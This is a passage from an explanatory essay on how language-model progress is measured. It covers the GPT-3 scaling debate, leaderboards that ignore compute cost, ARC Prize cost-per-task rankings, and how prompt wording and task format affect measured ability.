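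The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. Predictions of overall scores for models with ten times more compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points. Errors grew for predictions further ahead, and the method worked badly when all the known scores were low, because the curve had not yet started to climb. Individual tasks were harder to predict than overall scores. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but far larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks.

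An error of 6 points is small compared with the gains between generations of models, but it's more than twice the gap between GPT-3 and BERT-Large on SuperGLUE. Forecasts like these can predict roughly how the next generation will score, but they can't reliably rank similar models. Predictability also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures general ability, since scores on a narrow skill could rise just as smoothly.

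### Which predictions held

The defenders' main prediction, that larger models would keep improving across many tasks, held up well. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* was wrong about how other companies would react. It argued that Google's labs lacked the conviction to copy OpenAI and that an arms race was unlikely, but less than two years after GPT-3, Google had built a model three times larger. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, credited GPT-3 with first showing that large language models could do few-shot learning, and listed four other large models that had since set few-shot records. On whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, Gwern's essay now has an editor's note from October 2025 that reads "Roughly, yes".

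Gwern had also estimated by eye that models would solve WinoGrande by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters. GPT-4's below-trend score on it is weak evidence against that guess.

nostalgebraist's doubts about the flat curves have aged worse. On the reading test DROP, for example, DeepSeek's 2026 base model came close to the best fine-tuned score of 2020 with just one example in its prompt. Better data and training methods probably helped as well as scale. nostalgebraist also wrote off WiC, where GPT-3 had scored no better than chance, but another commenter soon reported that someone had closed half the gap just by rewriting the prompt. That curve had been flat partly because of the prompt.

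The prediction of gradual gains was right for averages but not for every task. In November 2021, nostalgebraist added a note about early BIG-Bench results, which included two tasks with smooth gains and two with sudden jumps at around 100 billion parameters. Epoch AI later found a similar mix.

nostalgebraist's boldest claim in 2021 was that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or really even GPT-2, was not. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". As a forecast of what language models would achieve, this was wrong: by 2026 they had solved famous open problems in mathematics. It's harder to say whether it was wrong about size alone, because developers have also trained newer models to work through problems step by step and given them tools. nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed every claim in the essay even when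 publishing it.

The defenders committed to less on this point. Gwern asked what models would learn if scaled up further, and answered "I don't know".

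## The case that leaderboards which ignore compute misdirect research

nostalgebraist complained about a single paper. Other researchers objected to the scoreboards themselves, some of them before GPT-3 existed. A table of SuperGLUE scores, for example, puts GPT-3 just above a fine-tuned BERT-Large and gives no hint of the 500-fold difference in size. Such a ranking is compute-agnostic, meaning that it takes no account of the compute, model size or data behind a score. The critics argued that researchers who compete for places in it will do whatever raises the score, at any cost, and neglect work that the ranking can't register.

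### What a leaderboard values and what a user values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, put this argument in economic terms. Economists call the benefit that a consumer gets from a product its utility. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treated the leaderboard as one consumer of language models and the person who uses them as another. They admitted that this is an unusual way to describe a leaderboard, but it let them compare the two sets of preferences directly:

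leaderboard's utility = f(rank)

user's utility = g(accuracy, size, energy use, speed, …)

Nobody knows the exact form of g, which differs from user to user. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assumed only that a user is never worse off when a model improves in one respect and stays the same in the others. Under the first formula, a gain in accuracy counts only if it lifts a model past a rival, and the cost of running the model doesn't count.

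Suppose a company has to sort a million customer messages a month and can choose between two models. Model B is slightly more accurate than Model A but costs a hundred times as much to run.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Place on the leaderboard | Second | First |
| Running cost per month | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Mistakes per month | 90,000 | 86,000 |
| Total cost if each mistake costs $5 | $451,000 | $530,000 |
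| Total cost if each mistake costs $50 | $4,501,000 | $4,400,000 |

Model B prevents 4,000 mistakes for an extra $99,000, or $24.75 each. It is worth the extra money only to a company that loses more than that on each mistake, but the leaderboard ranks it first for every company. Model B's developers could save a customer $50,000 a month by halving its running cost, but its rank would not improve. Model A's developers would take first place by raising its accuracy half a point, even if the change made the model a thousand times more expensive.

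Ethayarajh and Jurafsky thought leaderboards that ignore compute left people who wanted a cheap and fairly accurate model with little choice. They pointed to the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where most entries were large models with scores above 85%. The site listed model sizes but ranked models by accuracy. This is weak evidence that the ranking encouraged researchers to build large models, since large models would also fill the leaderboard if smaller ones didn't work as well.

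Their other example was GPT-3. They argued that a highly ranked model can have no utility for users if it is too impractical to run, and that this was true of GPT-3 for some time. When they wrote, people could use it only through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI restricted access. The example is now weaker for customers, because with a paid service they don't have to buy and run the hardware. It is stronger for researchers who wanted to retrain the model or examine its weights.

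Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledged that developers build more efficient models anyway because users want them. For example, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of BERT's measured language ability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore claim only that leaderboards add nothing to the existing demand for efficiency.

### Buying a higher score

A year before GPT-3, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) described much of the field's progress in *Green AI* as "buying" stronger results with computing power. They looked at 60 papers from three leading AI conferences and noted what each presented as its main contribution. Of the papers from ACL, the main conference on natural language processing, 90% aimed for better accuracy and 10% for better efficiency. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the imbalance is large.

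They summed up the cost of a published result in a formula:

cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

The total compute behind a result is proportional to the product of E, the compute needed to process one example, D, the number of training examples, and H, the number of experiments run to find the best settings. A team that doubles E, trains on ten times as much data and runs five times as many experiments therefore uses 100 times as much compute. The number of experiments can be large. Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks in one search for a better design. A leaderboard that shows only the final model's score leaves out all of this compute.

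Ignoring compute also makes it hard to tell why one model beats another. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) repeated BERT's training with different settings and amounts of data. It concluded that Google had significantly undertrained BERT, and that with better training BERT could match or beat every model that had been published since. Researchers who took the rankings as evidence of better designs were partly seeing differences in training effort.

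Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020), in *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models*, compared the record-setting models of the previous two years. They could not fully separate the effects of design, data and compute. Other researchers could no longer download BooksCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 books used to train GPT, BERT and several later models.

*On "Scientific Debt" in NLP* (2023) proposes that developers keep training the best models they can, with as much data as they like, but also release a version trained on a standard collection of text. Other researchers could then compare designs fairly. This would add to a developer's costs, though, and a ranking by score doesn't reward it.

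### Linzen on the standard recipe

Tal Linzen, who studied language at Johns Hopkins University, was more concerned about data than money. His goal in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) was models that learn language as efficiently as people do and apply it as reliably to new situations. He thought the standard way to get a high score led researchers away from that goal. They trained a network to fill in blanks in a vast amount of text, fine-tuned it on a benchmark's training examples, and tested it on other examples from the same source.

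The recipe puts no limit on the amount of text in the first step. By Linzen's estimates, it grew about fortyfold in a year.

| Model | Date | Words of training text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 3.3 billion |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 13 billion |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 28 billion |
| T5 | October 2019 | 130 billion |

T5, a Google model, scored about 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE and came within a point of the estimated human score. Linzen attributed the jump mainly to scale, because the two models had similar designs and training. T5's training text contained at least 1,300 times as many words as a person encounters before adulthood, which is fewer than 100 million. A leaderboard like SuperGLUE's would not show that a model had learned unusually well from tens of millions of words.

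Linzen also objected to drawing the training and test examples from the same source. For some benchmarks, researchers paid people to write a sentence that contradicted a given one, and the writers often just inserted "not". A fine-tuned model learns to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. This works on the test because the same kind of writers produced it, but it fails on a pair like "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping". After fine-tuning on one of these datasets, BERT scored well on its test, but when given a sentence saying that a detective followed a suspect, it was still likely to conclude that the suspect had followed the detective.

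Many researchers had documented failures like these. Linzen complained that their papers, though well respected, "do not influence the trajectory of mainstream model development". Linzen did not measure this influence, but noted that GLUE's expert-written diagnostic examples, which exposed some of these weaknesses, had attracted much less attention than its headline score.

Linzen accepted competition for higher benchmark scores, because a shared score can divide work productively among groups that build benchmarks, groups that invent methods, and groups with the engineering skill and hardware to train large models. But Linzen thought the groups with the hardware were optimizing for the wrong score. Part of Linzen's solution was to add leaderboards that limit all models to the same modest amount of training text.

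GPT-3 answered one of these objections but strengthened the other. Linzen wanted models that could do a task with minimal instruction and without fine-tuning on the benchmark, and Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 this way. But its 300 billion training tokens come to about 210 billion words, more than 2,000 times Linzen's estimate for a person.

### Whether a penalty on compute would have hidden the value of scale

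A 2020 ranking of models by score per parameter would have made GPT-3 look like a failure beside BERT-Large. Researchers who trusted it might have stopped building larger models and missed the gains that followed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and two universities, supports Gwern's emphasis on scale. It estimates that growth in compute improved language models more than better algorithms did, though noisy benchmark data limit the estimate's precision.

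Rankings that ignore how developers reached a score also have a more general defense. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the usual rule as "anything goes on the training set", followed by open competition on the test set, and credits benchmarks with driving progress. Such a rule allows an unfashionable method to win, and in 2020 many researchers considered simply making models bigger to be such a method.

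These are good arguments against penalizing compute, but not against reporting it, which is what most of the critics wanted. Schwartz and colleagues called expensive research valuable and asked only that researchers give efficiency more weight alongside accuracy. Reporting compute would also have helped the case for scale, because a graph of score against compute shows the effect of making models larger, which a leaderboard rank doesn't show.

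Brown and colleagues graphed score against model size and reported how much compute they used, so the complaint about ignoring compute applies more to the SuperGLUE leaderboard than to the GPT-3 paper. But the paper's graphs can't show whether a different design would have reached the same scores with less compute.

### Record scores and unequal access to hardware

Researchers call the best published result on a benchmark the state of the art, or SOTA. Critics use "SOTA-chasing" for papers that report a record score but contribute little of lasting value. Conference reviewing encourages such papers. Anna Rogers, a researcher in natural language processing, cited a three-line review from 2019 whose main criticism was that the paper's results did not beat the best existing models. She blamed overloaded reviewers who use a record as a shortcut for judging quality. Mitchell Gordon (2021), in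 an essay on redefining SOTA, wrote that researchers respond by presenting their work as a record even when it would make more sense as a scientific study.

Other critics put more blame on how conferences assign papers to reviewers. In November 2021, ACL's reviewing system had about 3,000 submissions and relied heavily on software to match them with reviewers, many of whom were students or worked on other topics. An author who can't count on an expert reviewer needs an argument that anyone can follow, such as a record score. If this is the main cause of score-chasing, reporting compute on leaderboards will not do much to fix it, because a hurried reviewer could just as easily reject a paper for failing to set an efficiency record.

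Competition over scores has also had practical benefits. The linguist Mark Liberman credits measurable evaluation, which Charles Wayne promoted at the US defense research agency DARPA, with sustaining government funding for language research for three decades from the mid-1980s. Funding had collapsed before that, and scores let officials see progress. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, keeps the shared tests but makes participants sign a form that forbids them from explicitly advertising their results.

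Rogers had made a separate argument about money in a June 2019 post, "How the Transformers Broke NLP Leaderboards". (Transformers are the type of network used in BERT, GPT-3 and most later language models.) Ethayarajh and Jurafsky drew on the post to argue that leaderboards that ignore cost do the most harm to researchers with few resources. These researchers can't afford to train the largest models, and they get no credit for building cheaper ones.

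The best figures on this inequality come from a July 2021 survey of 312 researchers in natural language processing, reported in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023). Of the 229 who said how many GPUs (the chips used to train most models) they could use, about 62% had fewer than eight. The 15 best-equipped respondents, each with more than 100, had 86% of all the GPUs in the survey, while the bottom 88% shared less than 10%.

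Many respondents said that this affected their work:

- 57.4% had been unable to run an important experiment in the previous year because they lacked compute.
- 34.3% often or always lacked the compute to reproduce earlier results.
- 30.1% had received requests from reviewers in the previous three years for experiments they could not afford. Most respondents who judged such requests considered them unjustified.

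Lee and colleagues found no evidence that industry in general had significantly more compute than universities, and a few extreme cases accounted for most of the difference. They warned that their survey sample was not representative, and no one from Africa responded. People short of hardware may have been more likely to answer. The survey shows a real hardship, but it can't show how much of it is due to leaderboards, because large models would be expensive even if nobody ranked them.

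Almost 90% of respondents said they would consider submitting work on efficient methods to a dedicated part of a conference. This result led EMNLP, another major conference, to set one up in 2022.

### Ways of reporting cost

The simplest remedy is to add columns to the leaderboard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky wanted leaderboards to require submitters to report each model's size, training time, speed and energy use. Visitors could then filter out models that were too large for them, or choose how much each measure counts and re-rank the rest. A programmer working on an online game might care most about speed, and a researcher about accuracy.

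Choosing a unit for compute is difficult. Schwartz and colleagues rejected carbon emissions because they depend on the local power supply, and running time because it depends on the hardware. Parameter counts also work poorly, because two models of the same size can do very different amounts of calculation. Schwartz and colleagues recommended counting the additions and multiplications needed to produce a result, a total that doesn't depend on the machine. But this count leaves out memory use, and two versions of the same model can differ in how much calculation they do.

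Some respondents to the 2021 survey suggested a Pareto frontier, which avoids combining accuracy and cost into one number. A model is on the frontier if no other model beats it on one measure without being worse on the other. In the example above, Models A and B are both on the frontier because one is cheaper and the other is more accurate. A third model with 90.5% accuracy at twice Model A's price would be off it, since Model A is both cheaper and more accurate. Users can see from the frontier which models are worth considering, then decide how much to pay for accuracy.

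Gordon's remedy is to report a curve instead of a single score. Researchers would test a new method with several amounts of data and compute and show that it improves faster than its rivals. In machine translation, for example, older systems built from tables of phrases do better than neural networks when there is little training text but worse when there is plenty. A single score measured with either amount of text would be misleading about the other. Gordon wanted benchmarks to supply training sets in several fixed sizes so that researchers could compare these curves fairly.

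If two methods' curves of score against compute cross only at a very large scale, a poorly funded team with eight GPUs will never see the crossing. The team could still show that its method is better at small scale, which it can't do in a ranking by top score.

### Leaderboards that show the cost per task

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, has adopted several of these ideas. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, uses visual puzzles that were each solved by at least two members of the public without training. The third uses unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, with a line joining each model's results at different levels of reasoning. These lines typically flatten, so extra thinking time improves scores less and less. The leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

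That limit can change which model ranks first, as OpenAI's o3 shows. In 2025, Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reported that the original ARC-AGI results were widely criticized for ignoring compute. It put o3's cost at about $200 per task in its economical mode and $3,400 in a mode that used 172 times as much compute. These figures are inconsistent, because 172 times $200 is $34,400. But even at $3,400 per task, running the expensive mode on three tasks would cost more than $10,000, and it would drop off the leaderboard however well it scored.

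ARC Prize's 2025 competition limited the compute that entrants could use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2's private test at $0.20 per task. Earlier in 2025, Data Phoenix had reported that o3's expensive mode was not expected to exceed 20% on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough because the o3 figure is a projection, but NVARC's system cost about 17,000 times less per task than even the lower estimate for o3.

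This result also shows a weakness of judging models by cost per task. ARC Prize describes competition entries as purpose-built for its puzzles, whereas o3 is a general model that also writes code and answers questions. A specialized system will often do its one task more cheaply, and its cost per task doesn't include the work of developing it. A ranking that favors low cost can therefore reward narrow systems over more generally capable ones.

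Outside developers can also submit results to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which has a cost column. In July 2026, a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games of ARC-AGI-3 for $2,986. Because those games are public, the score is weaker evidence that Tycho can handle new games than a score on hidden games would be.

### How developers choose which benchmarks to highlight

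The critics of 2019 and 2020 mostly worried about a few shared leaderboards. By 2025, developers were announcing models in blog posts and press releases and choosing which scores to feature. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks highlighted in 139 model releases that year from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in releases from only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. The most common, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, and the fifteenth most common appeared in only 16%.

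Developers also disagreed about what the same benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes used it as evidence of reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Such labels make it hard to tell whether a developer has improved a model or just described its results more favorably.

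Baack and colleagues concluded that developers use highlighted benchmarks mainly to tell a story of progress that suits their position in the market. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam in release announcements came after this criticism. Developers also increasingly feature tests from within their own industry. Of the people who wrote the highlighted benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3% worked in industry and 33.0% in academia, and OpenAI featured ten benchmarks that it had created.

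The fragmentation also has more innocent causes. The releases included models that generate images, audio and video, which need different tests. Almost 72% of the benchmarks were less than about three years old, as one would expect when models quickly become too capable for older ones. Baack and colleagues also left out technical reports, where developers often publish much longer tables.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's model fits this situation less well, because it assumes that everyone competes for rank on the same test. A developer that chooses its own benchmarks can come first on some of them without leading any shared leaderboard. Adding a compute column to one leaderboard doesn't prevent this, because a developer whose model uses a lot of compute there can feature a different test in its next announcement.

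## Does a prompted score show what a model can do?

Even on the same benchmark, a model's score depends on how the questions are worded. In *GPT Understands, Too*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) asked the language model BERT-Base to fill in the country that a place belongs to. When the prompt ended with "is located in which country?" and a blank, BERT-Base got 31.4% right. When they put the word "In" before the blank, it got 51.1%. The added word gave no information about where any place is, so the first score must have understated what the model could do.

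Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. Much of the disagreement about GPT-3 depends on how well few-shot prompts do this.

### Ecological evaluation

In a 2021 essay, nostalgebraist argued that prompts "vastly underestimate" what a language model can do. To find out whether a mouse can learn a maze, a psychologist puts food at the end. The mouse wants the food, so it will find the way if it can. A language model has no such reason to give the right answer. Its training rewarded it for predicting how texts continue, and the people who wrote those texts made many mistakes. After a page of bad reasoning, the best prediction is often more bad reasoning.

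The essay's alternative is "ecological evaluation", which means testing an ability in a setting where training rewards the model for using it. The simplest way is to fine-tune the model on labeled examples of the task. Researchers can also build the model into a program that plays a text-based game, and reward the program for winning. If the model contains useful information, the program will tend to learn to use it. Either method can leave the model's own weights fixed and train only a small added component.

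nostalgebraist complained that the researchers who tested models this way mostly used small ones like BERT. People interested in very large models relied on prompts, or on their own impression of whether the output seemed smart.

### Two opposite errors

To answer a prompted question, a model has to work out what the task is and then do it. If it gets no credit when it misunderstands, its score is roughly

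score = share of questions where it understands the task × accuracy on those questions

Suppose a small model and a large one are equally good at a task, and each gets 80% right when it identifies the task from the prompt. The small model does so for 40% of the prompts and the large one for 90%. If both fail on the other prompts, they will score 32% and 72%.

Both scores are below 80%, so prompting has understated both models' skill. It has also made the large model look more than twice as skilled as the small one, when it is only better at interpreting prompts. nostalgebraist thought that people who saw scores rise with model size overlooked this second error. A customer would still be right to prefer the large model, because understanding requests is useful in itself, but it would be a mistake to treat the whole difference in scores as a difference in skill at a task such as translation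 or arithmetic.

Rewording the prompt until the model does well makes the model less likely to misunderstand the task, but also gives it human help. The person who rewords the prompt knows the language and the task, so the score partly reflects that person's skill. If researchers try harder to find good prompts for the largest model, they will exaggerate the benefit of size.

### What examples add to a translation prompt

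GPT-3 translated French much better with 64 examples in its prompt than with none, even though nobody could learn French from 64 pairs of sentences. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tried to find out why by rewording the prompts. One new prompt put the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. Another included the statement that a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase". The table gives results for Curie, the second-largest GPT-3 model on OpenAI's service, in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one.

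| Prompt | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" labels | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

With the simple labels, the model scored no better with ten examples than with none. A single example lowered the score, because the model sometimes treated the example as the start of a story and carried its subject into the next translation.

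This small experiment covered one pair of languages and doesn't show that examples are useless. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples for a model that Reynolds and McDonell took to be Curie. None of their prompts scored that high, and they couldn't run the 64-example test. They also got lower scores with OpenAI's format than OpenAI had published, so the model or its settings may have changed.

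The blogger janus expanded on this work in a post called "Language models are 0-shot interpreters", which nostalgebraist summarized with approval. janus noticed that when a zero-shot prompt failed, the model often hadn't tried to translate, but had produced a blank line or repeated the French. An average score doesn't distinguish these failures from bad translations. A model that scores about 36 when it translates, but does so only half the time, will average about 18, the same as a model that always translates badly. janus tested whether zero-shot translations were as good as few-shot ones when the model did attempt them, and the results seemed to confirm that they were. So the examples apparently helped mainly by making it clear that the task was translation, which the model could already do well.

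janus also compared each prompt with one that gave no information about the task. Larger models got a bigger share of their improvement from the zero-shot prompt alone, and a smaller share from the examples. OpenAI had emphasized that larger models benefit more from examples, but they also need them less.

Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) tested this by corrupting the translation examples given to a model. Altering the source sentences in the examples made the model's translations surprisingly little worse, but altering the example translations could reduce quality drastically. If the model were learning from the examples how one language corresponds to the other, both changes should have hurt it. It seemed instead to use the examples mostly as a guide to the kind of text it should produce.

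### A better prompt for comparing word meanings

On WiC, the SuperGLUE task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Brockman (2023), in a blog post for the writing-software company HyperWrite, tried a prompt with ten solved examples, each explaining what the word meant in both sentences before comparing the meanings. For instance, doors that "admit onto the yard" provide passage, while someone who admits an error takes responsibility. With this prompt, the original GPT-3 scored 60%.

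Brockman also presented the examples as JSON, a format for structured data, and as computer code. The table shows accuracy in percent for the original model and two of its successors.

| | Plain text | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (original Davinci) | 60 | 57 | 55 |
| text-davinci-002 | 39 | 63 | 65 |
| text-davinci-003 | 68 | 69 | 67 |

The original model beats text-davinci-002 by 21 points when the prompts are written in plain text, but loses by 10 when they are written as code. Text-davinci-002's score of 39% is below chance, so it can't be a fair measure of how well the model understands words.

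The original model's 60% shows that it had some ability that OpenAI's test missed, but it is still well below the 69.6% that a fine-tuned BERT-Large scored. Text-davinci-003 came close to 69.6%, though Brockman warned that the later models might have seen the test questions in training.

### Fake arithmetic

Translation and ordinary addition are poor tests of whether a model can learn from its prompt, because the model already knows both languages and how to add. A better test would use what nostalgebraist called "fake arithmetics", in which familiar symbols have new meanings. nostalgebraist wrote that a model with a general reasoning ability could pick these up from a suitable prompt.

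For example, a prompt could use the plus sign to mean "double the first number, then add the second":

3 + 4 = 10, 5 + 1 = 11, 2 + 6 = 10, 4 + 3 = ?

The right answer is 11. A model that uses the examples only to recognize a task it already knows will answer 7, however many it sees. If a model can work out the rule, its accuracy should rise as it sees more examples. Researchers would need to test many such rules, in case the model had seen one of them in training.

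*WinoDict*, the benchmark of invented words, is close to this test. It gives the model a definition instead of making it infer a rule, so it tests only whether the model can apply something new. Even the largest GPT-3 was much less reliable with invented words than with words it had learned in training.

The original paper's best evidence that examples do more than identify a task is the letter puzzle, on which GPT-3 improved steeply with more examples. janus's explanation fits translation well, but extending it to every few-shot result would be a mistake.

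By 2025, researchers no longer disputed that few-shot prompting works. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) calls it the one ability that models trained only to predict text indisputably have, but notes that findings about why these models perform as they do still conflict. It also argues that the models lack some kinds of human-like reasoning because they fail at tasks that people find trivial. That inference depends on the quality of the tests, since a model can fail because of a question's format as well as its content.

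### Formats that penalize small models

Developmental psychologists have the same difficulty with young children, who may know an answer but misunderstand the question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested whether harder formats lower the scores of weaker models more than those of stronger ones. Hu and Frank gave 13 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in an easier and a harder format.

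In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is a tempting answer. The model had to write the answer in the harder format, while in the easier one the researchers checked whether it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. They tested grammar in a similar way, either asking the model which of two sentences was more correct or just comparing the probabilities it gave them. They also tested number patterns and predicting the last word of a passage.

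Models generally did better in the easier format, and the difference tended to shrink as they got larger. The main exception was the Pythia family, where the difference stayed about the same on several tasks. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model on number patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training, and both abilities showed up earlier in the easier format. Researchers who used only the harder format could have concluded that an ability appeared suddenly at a certain size, when smaller models already had part of it.

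These results support nostalgebraist's warning that prompted scores can exaggerate the benefit of model size. They apply more to the GPT-3 paper's translation and arithmetic tests, where the model had to write its answer, than to its multiple-choice benchmarks. On those, OpenAI compared the probabilities of the options, which is similar to Hu and Frank's easier format. Hu and Frank didn't study prompts with solved examples, which may help small models cope with a harder format.

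### Unequal tests for people and models

Comparisons with people can be unfair for the same reason. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) re-examined a finding that language models were worse than people at sentences with one clause inside another. After "The actors that the doctor near the cabinets", for example, the next verb must be singular to match "doctor", even though the other two nouns are plural. GPT-3 had done no better than chance on the hardest sentences of this kind.

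In the earlier studies, people had received instructions, 40 practice trials and feedback after every answer, while the models had received no preparation. Before each question, Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, two correct sentences with simpler nesting. Chinchilla did worse than chance in two of the difficult conditions without these examples, but made fewer errors than people in every condition when it had them. With eight example sentences, its error rate was below 10% in every condition. A model one-tenth the size also beat people when given the same prompts.

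Lampinen then reanalyzed the human data and found that people seemed to perform close to chance when they first saw the hardest sentences, even after practice. The comparison still isn't exact, because people had to spot errors in Italian, while the models chose between two verbs in English. But the original finding mostly showed that practice helps.

### Giving every model the same training first

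Another way to make a test fairer is to give all the models the same training on the task before comparing them, which applies ecological evaluation to a ranking. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-2 and BERT models of similar size, using several kinds of training. One was P-tuning, the method that changed nostalgebraist's mind about whether anyone could measure a GPT model's hidden ability.

A language model converts each token of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. P-tuning adds tokens that don't correspond to any real word, and an algorithm adjusts their numbers to improve the model's answers. On SuperGLUE, Liu and colleagues trained the model's weights along with these numbers, so this was a form of fine-tuning. The table gives average scores on seven of the eight tasks.

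| | BERT-Base | GPT-2 Base | BERT-Large | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 109 million | 117 million | 335 million | 345 million |
| Written prompt, no training | 46.0 | 48.2 | 45.0 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 63.0 | 72.5 | 63.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a written prompt | 67.1 | 70.2 | 73.1 | 74.9 |
| P-tuning | 68.4 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 75.6 |

BERT-Large beats GPT-2 Medium by 9.4 points with ordinary fine-tuning but loses by one point with P-tuning. P-tuning's artificial tokens explain little of this change, because fine-tuning GPT-2 with a written prompt works almost as well. Turning each question into a blank for the model to fill helped most, since that is closer to what GPT-2 learned to do in its original training. Liu and colleagues chose their settings using the same questions they reported scores for, so leads of one or two points aren't reliable.

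The measured benefit of size also depends on the method. Without training, or with ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-2 Medium does about as well as a model one-third its size, but with P-tuning it leads by 5.2 points. In the essay, nostalgebraist predicts that the second error will exaggerate the benefit of size, but here the benefit didn't show up in the usual tests.

LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, shows the same thing with the models' weights frozen. Its items are sentences with the last word missing, such as "Dante was born in". With written prompts, BERT-Large got 33.5% right and MegatronLM, a GPT-style model more than 30 times larger, got 23.1%. With P-tuning, BERT-Large got 54.6% and MegatronLM got 64.2%.

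GPT-3 scored lower than some much smaller models with trained prompts. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that a version of Google's T5 over 220 times smaller than GPT-3 beat its few-shot score on SuperGLUE, with only the prompt trained. With GPT-3's written prompts, T5 models did far worse than GPT-3 models of comparable size. T5's prompts had the advantage of being trained on full sets of labeled examples. But Liu and colleagues P-tuned ALBERT, a much smaller relative of BERT, on only 32 examples per task, the number GPT-3 saw. It beat GPT-3 on six of seven tasks, though on two of them by about a point or less. Neither team trained prompts for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so we can't tell from these studies how much ability its written prompts concealed.

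### What training can miss or add

Training on a task doesn't always bring out an ability. GPT-2 Medium scored 63.1 after ordinary fine-tuning but 75.6 with P-tuning. *P-Tuning v2* (2021) found that earlier ways of training prompts, including the original P-tuning, could do poorly on smaller models and on question answering. Still, training pushes toward a higher score, which an ordinary prompt doesn't do, so it can bring out a useful ability that would otherwise go unused.

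Training can also create an ability that wasn't there. nostalgebraist thought this mattered little, because researchers could get the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the model's bias terms, a small set of offsets inside the network, which suggested that training mostly strengthens or weakens existing patterns. That is plausible when training is light, but a model trained on thousands of examples can also learn the quirks of a dataset, as BERT did when it took "not" as a sign of contradiction. Training only the prompt and freezing the model's weights doesn't fully solve this. The LAMA prompts were trained on facts whose answers were distributed much like those in the test, so a prompt could have picked up which birthplaces were common without helping the model recall where any particular person was born.

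Equal training therefore can't show a model's true ability in the abstract, but it can help a company choose a model to fine-tune on its own data. That company should care how models rank after such training, even if the top-ranked model does badly when first prompted. A company whose staff will only type requests should compare models on requests like theirs, and count a misunderstood request as a failure.

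## Do different benchmarks measure one general ability?

Finnveden plotted GPT-3's benchmark scores against its loss and found that translation, trivia and pronoun puzzle scores improved at similar rates. If scores move together across models from every developer, GPT-3's defenders can also argue that a developer who raises one score will probably raise the others, so chasing scores would improve general capability. Researchers have now checked hundreds of models and found that scores do move together, but it is harder to establish that a developer can't raise one score alone.

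### From correlations to a general factor

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose we test several models on math and coding. The rank correlation between the two tests is 1 if the models finish in the same order on both, about 0 if the order on one doesn't help predict the order on the other, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

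Epoch AI calculated these correlations for the benchmarks in its database and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a coding test ranks models in much the same order as a math test. But part of this agreement is trivial, because some benchmarks have scores for models released anywhere from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank the oldest of these below the newest.

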